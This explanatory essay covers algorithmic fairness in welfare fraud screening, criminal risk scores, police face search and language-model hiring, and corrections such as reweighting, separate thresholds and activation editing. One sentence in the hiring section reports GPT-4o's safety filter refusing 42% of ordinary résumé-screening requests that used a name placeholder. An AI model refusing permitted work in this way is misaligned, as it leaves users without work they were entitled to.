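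Chien and colleagues examined 15 American legal actions over algorithmic discrimination and found that academic methods often do not answer the questions courts ask. Researchers typically calculate a measure such as the error gap from complete data, while courts ask whether the challenged practice caused the disparity, whether the disparity is large enough to matter, and whether the organisation could have avoided it.

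One common yardstick is the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for hiring that treats a disparity as substantial if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Chien and colleagues note that computer scientists rely on it far more than the law does. It would also be useless for fraud detection. In the invented Swedish example, 99.0% of one group and 99.6% of the other are not flagged, a ratio of over 99%, although the false positive rates differ by a factor of 2.4.

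Investigators often use regression to compare people who are alike in the factors that a decision can legitimately consider. In 2021 New York's financial regulator used it to examine complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, and found no unlawful discrimination. Regression treats the factors it holds constant as fair, so if a credit score is biased, comparing people with the same score hides that bias. Tenants who sued the screening company SafeRent argued that its scores relied on credit histories that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. In 2024 the company settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores people with housing vouchers. Chien and colleagues found few tools for measuring how bias accumulates when one score feeds into another.

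Plaintiffs who prove a disparate impact can still lose if the organisation shows that it had a business need for the practice. Plaintiffs can respond by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need. Such an alternative often exists, because many models can be about equally accurate, but finding it usually requires the training data and a lot of computing. Most academic methods either give up some accuracy for fairness or search without any guarantee of finding the best model.

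Public data can partly replace what companies withhold. American mortgage lenders must report their lending decisions under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, and applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union for racial discrimination cited research based on those reports. Most other systems have no such record. Organisations also keep changing their models, so investigators may have to reconstruct an old version from fragments of code. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the variables stayed the same between the 2017–18 and 2020–21 versions. The journalists analysed the later version, so someone the city investigated in 2018 could not simply rely on their results.

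## What correction achieves

An organisation that finds an error gap can change the data, the label, the training, the threshold or the model's internals, or it can replace the model or stop using one. Better data help most when a system has seen too few examples of a group. They help much less when the cause is physical, such as melanin's effect on oximeter readings, or when the same biased process produces the new records. A better label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the hospital algorithm's top group, although that group then accounted for less of the spending. Both remedies require accurate information about what happened to people. Amsterdam had mostly old case files, so it tried to correct the training instead.

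### Amsterdam's Smart Check

City staff in Amsterdam read welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to an investigator, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the first reading. According to internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers.

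Amsterdam took more precautions than Rotterdam or Sweden had. Its model used only 15 pieces of information, none of which stated the applicant's sex or ethnicity. It was an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff could see what had raised a score. An employee checked each application that scored above 0.56, according to the city's entry in the Dutch register of algorithms. The city compared the results by group, first tried the model without consequences for applicants, and gave journalists the code as soon as they asked.

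Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, hoped it would make the process more efficient and remove bias, the Pulitzer Center reports. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was astonished when he heard of the plan. He told the reporters that using the algorithm on real people raised "unfixable problems".

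The training data were a weak point. They came from past investigations, and more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The label also depended on an official's judgement, so any prejudice in that judgement could pass into the model.

To compare groups, the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that equal shares would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model produced these figures:

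| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating. Applicants who needed no investigation therefore made up a smaller part of the non-Dutch group, so the city's measure understates the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants who needed none. Even if the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed none.

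The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. When caseworkers chose which applications to investigate, they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and foreign nationals apparently less often than Dutch people. Overall, the model showed more bias against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did.

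### The reweighted model goes live

The city tried to correct only the bias against foreign and non-Western nationals. It reweighted the training data, so that some cases counted for more than others when the model learned. Suppose that officials had labelled 400 of 1,000 Western applicants and 600 of 1,000 non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If nationality and label were unrelated, there would be 500 in each group. A common formula gives each case the weight

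$$w = \frac{\text{number of such cases expected if group and label were unrelated}}{\text{actual number of such cases}}$$

A Western applicant with the label then counts 500/400 = 1.25 times and a non-Western one 500/600 = 0.83 times. For applicants without the label, these weights are swapped. In the weighted data, half of each group has the label, so nationality no longer helps predict the label.

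This correction is right only if the difference came from the officials' prejudice and not from the applications themselves. Nobody can tell which from the old files, because they record only what the officials decided.

On the earlier applications, the method made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, as the city wanted. But the reliability of a flag now differed more between Dutch and foreign applicants, as expected from the impossibility results. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap also grew.

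From June to August 2023 the model screened every new application, and its flags led to real investigations. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones. In most comparisons the bias was the reverse of the first model's. The city opened more investigations instead of fewer, and they uncovered problems about as often as those caseworkers had started. In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

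The extra investigations occurred because the model learned from files in which over half the cases deserved an investigation, so it scored ordinary applicants too high. A higher threshold could have fixed that. Nobody seems to have explained the reversed bias. Three months of applications are a fairly small sample, so chance may account for part of it, and the new applicants may have differed from those in the old files. The pilot also can't show whether caseworkers would have been fairer to the same applicants, because the model made all the selections. The city could have found out by leaving a random share of the applications to caseworkers.

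The figures are also somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. It could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

Abandoning the model ended its errors but returned the work to caseworkers, whose selections had disadvantaged women in the earlier comparison. A city that abandons a biased model therefore also has to consider whether its replacement is biased.

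### A separate threshold for each group

An office can also leave the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. In the earlier fraud example, honest claims averaged 40 points in group A and 45 in group B, and a threshold of 60 flagged 2.3% of honest claims in A and 6.7% in B. Raising B's threshold to 65 lowers its rate to 2.3% as well.

How much fraud the office misses after the correction depends on why B's scores were higher. If fraudulent claims average 65 points in both groups, with the same spread as honest ones, the office will catch only 50% of the fraud in B instead of 69%. But if B's fraudulent claims average 70, the model is adding five points to everyone in B, and the office will catch 69% of the fraud there with the new threshold, the same as in A.

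Separate thresholds may be unlawful even in that second case. The office investigates a member of group A who scores 62 but not a member of group B with the same score, which is direct discrimination because the only reason is the group. Since 1991, American law has expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. European law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but an organisation generally cannot justify direct discrimination by sex or ethnicity by showing that its overall error rates are more equal. Separate thresholds also require the organisation to know every applicant's group. Reweighting is probably easier to defend because it uses the group only during training and then applies one rule to everybody.

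### What fairness costs in accuracy

Developers can also set a limit on the gap during training, so that the software looks for the most accurate model within that limit. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai did this with ProPublica's data on COMPAS. They first trained a model without a limit and found that it widened the disparity in the data. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. This can happen when a model must give the same answer for everyone with a certain record. If 60% of them have a high rating, the model will be right most often by rating them all high-risk. A study of American mortgage applications by one of the two researchers also found that a model widened the racial gap in its training data.

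They then trained a series of models with ever smaller differences between the groups' ratings. In the most equal one, accuracy was 31% lower for Black defendants and 4.5% lower for others. This seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's own ratings, since those data did not record who reoffended. For that, the researchers used a second dataset, which gave these numbers of errors:

| | Ordinary model | Most equal model |
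|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly rated high-risk | 63 | 2 |
| Other defendants wrongly rated high-risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black defendants wrongly rated low-risk | 107 | 250 |
| Other defendants wrongly rated low-risk | 124 | 171 |

(The article swaps its names for the two kinds of error partway through. The table follows its explanation of the results.)

The equal model made 87 fewer wrongful high-risk ratings but missed 190 more people who were recorded as reoffending. Equality alone did not require these changes. Wrongful ratings also almost disappeared among the other defendants, so the model seems to have become more lenient with everyone. The table therefore mixes the effects of leniency and equal treatment.

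Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the lost accuracy does not really harm society, because the records count arrests, and arrests are a biased measure of crime. They are right that a model can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime. But this doesn't rule out harm, since some of the 190 people presumably did commit new offences. Finding out how many would require a measure of reoffending that doesn't depend on the police.

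Since many models can be about equally accurate, a developer may be able to avoid the trade-off by searching for a less discriminatory alternative. The developer trains many models with different inputs, settings and random starting points, discards those that are clearly less accurate than the best, and picks the one with the smallest gap. A trade-off exists only among the best available models, so an organisation whose current model is not one of them can reduce the gap without losing accuracy by running this search.

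The search can also produce an apparent improvement that isn't real. Suppose a developer compares 50 models that all have a true gap of 5 points, and that the test measures each gap with an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The best of the 50 will appear to have a gap of about 1.6 points, just by chance. Testing the chosen model again on new cases would expose this.

### Replacing the police's face search

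The British government chose an Idemia algorithm for its new national face search. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with pictures of 401 people and about 180,000 custody images, much like the laboratory's test of the older software. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches where that person was in the database, and returned nobody when the person was absent. It therefore made no errors and had no error gap, a result the older software did not achieve at any threshold.

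Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a threshold low enough to cause false matches in 5% of searches, the false match rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over. At a threshold high enough that the algorithm missed 5% of people, it found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

The test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed. A blurred picture from a shop camera lowers the right person's score, while the much larger police database makes it more likely that some stranger scores high. Both effects narrow the range of thresholds that separates the right person from strangers, and together they might eliminate it. Even with good pictures, finding no false matches in about 3,900 searches is compatible with an actual false-match rate of up to roughly one in 1,300.

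In December 2025 the Home Office wrote that the algorithm "will be used" in the new service and promised to monitor its fairness. There seems to have been no public confirmation by late 2026 that the service was running. In a report that November, police inspectors still described an algorithm that wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, which suggests that forces had not yet switched.

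### Instructing a language model to be fair

An employer who rents a language model usually can't retrain it, but can tell it not to discriminate. Instructions ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of principles failed to prevent discrimination in Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring prompts. The researchers also tested four open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. In one, Mistral Small 24B, adding details about the employer widened the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points.

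GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. The gap remained about as large after the researchers deleted the praise for diversity from Meta's description, so that praise was not the cause. An employer therefore can't easily predict which details will make an instruction fail.

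An instruction also failed with the Japanese résumés in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, but replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the models' preference for women, which had averaged 0.16 points on a scale of 1 to 10. However, the placeholder triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests.

Removing the name worked so well because nothing else distinguished the male and female versions. Real applicants differ in other ways too. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 nameless résumés for Singapore, varying the languages, hobbies and voluntary work. The 18 models tested were good at inferring ethnicity and sex from these details, and favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and white men. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept languages identical across 620 résumés, and nine models still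 recovered demographic information at a rate of 0.757.

### Editing the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed how the open models represent race and sex. A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. After some rescaling, the difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, that stands for race inside the model. They found a direction for sex in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they replaced its activations *v* with

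$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction and *b* the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups' average positions are 1 and 3, every applicant ends up at 2, whether the name had put them at 0.8 or at 3.3. The rest of the activations stay the same.

After this edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a college rather than a name revealed the applicant's race, even though the researchers had derived the directions from invented texts that stated race and sex explicitly. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The study covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. Employers can't edit GPT or Claude this way, because only the developers have access to those models' internals.

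Later tests of related methods are less encouraging. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten small models, including two that remove a direction from the activations. Reducing one kind of bias often made another worse or made the model less coherent. However, they measured whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, which is quite different from making a hiring decision, and they edited only the last few layers.

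*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports a test of concept erasure, another such method, on Llama-3.1-8B with data from four question-and-answer forums. One version narrowed the gap between the sexes from 13.8 to 12.1 points on the English-language forum but widened it slightly on the other three.

### Whether the model is the right thing to correct

All these methods aim to improve the model's statistics. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Arvind Narayanan (2025) argues that this is the wrong target, because fairness is a property of the whole organisation that makes a decision. He gives the example of Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black ones when the state introduced a risk score for bail. This happened mainly because judges responded to the score by relaxing bail more in mostly white rural counties than in mixed urban ones. Within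 a county, both groups gained about equally. Adjusting the score would have left the difference between counties in place.

Equal error rates also don't show whether a system should exist. COMPAS without a racial gap would still help courts jail people for crimes they have not committed. Many hiring tools may not measure ability. Narayanan cites a test in which one video-assessment product gave a candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Sellers advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check whether the tools predict job performance. A tool that gave out scores at random would treat every group alike and pass. Narayanan argues that if a tool only covers up a broken hiring process, correcting the tool's bias does not fix that process.

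He adds that no formula can tell us how large a gap is acceptable. In 2016 white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon had chosen the areas by cost, and how far it should compensate for a history of segregation is a political question. Fairness methods that build in a hidden answer to that question may amount to disputed affirmative action, and people will resist them when they notice.

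Other philosophers and computer scientists defend the aim of making algorithms fair. Margaret Mitchell argues that it is morally important even though no system can be wholly fair, as Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli summarise in the same volume, *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* takes the term to cover whether a particular use of an algorithm is fair in its context, so an assessment of fairness can also consider the judges and the appeals procedure.

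Narayanan accepts error rates as a diagnostic that can reveal a discriminatory organisation, but objects to treating them as constraints to satisfy. He also lists cases where public pressure led to a repair, such as Facebook's changes to how it targets advertisements. His objection gives good reason to distrust an organisation that stops once its model passes an audit, but little reason to leave a known gap in error rates unrepaired. A face search that misidentifies Black women less often will put fewer of them under suspicion, even if police investigations don't improve. Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay deeper reform.

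Narayanan wants reforms that include explanations and appeals that work for the individual. These may not make the systems popular. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly. Narayanan thinks organisations resist appeals more than statistical repairs because appeals need staff, and saving on staff was a large part of why they automated.
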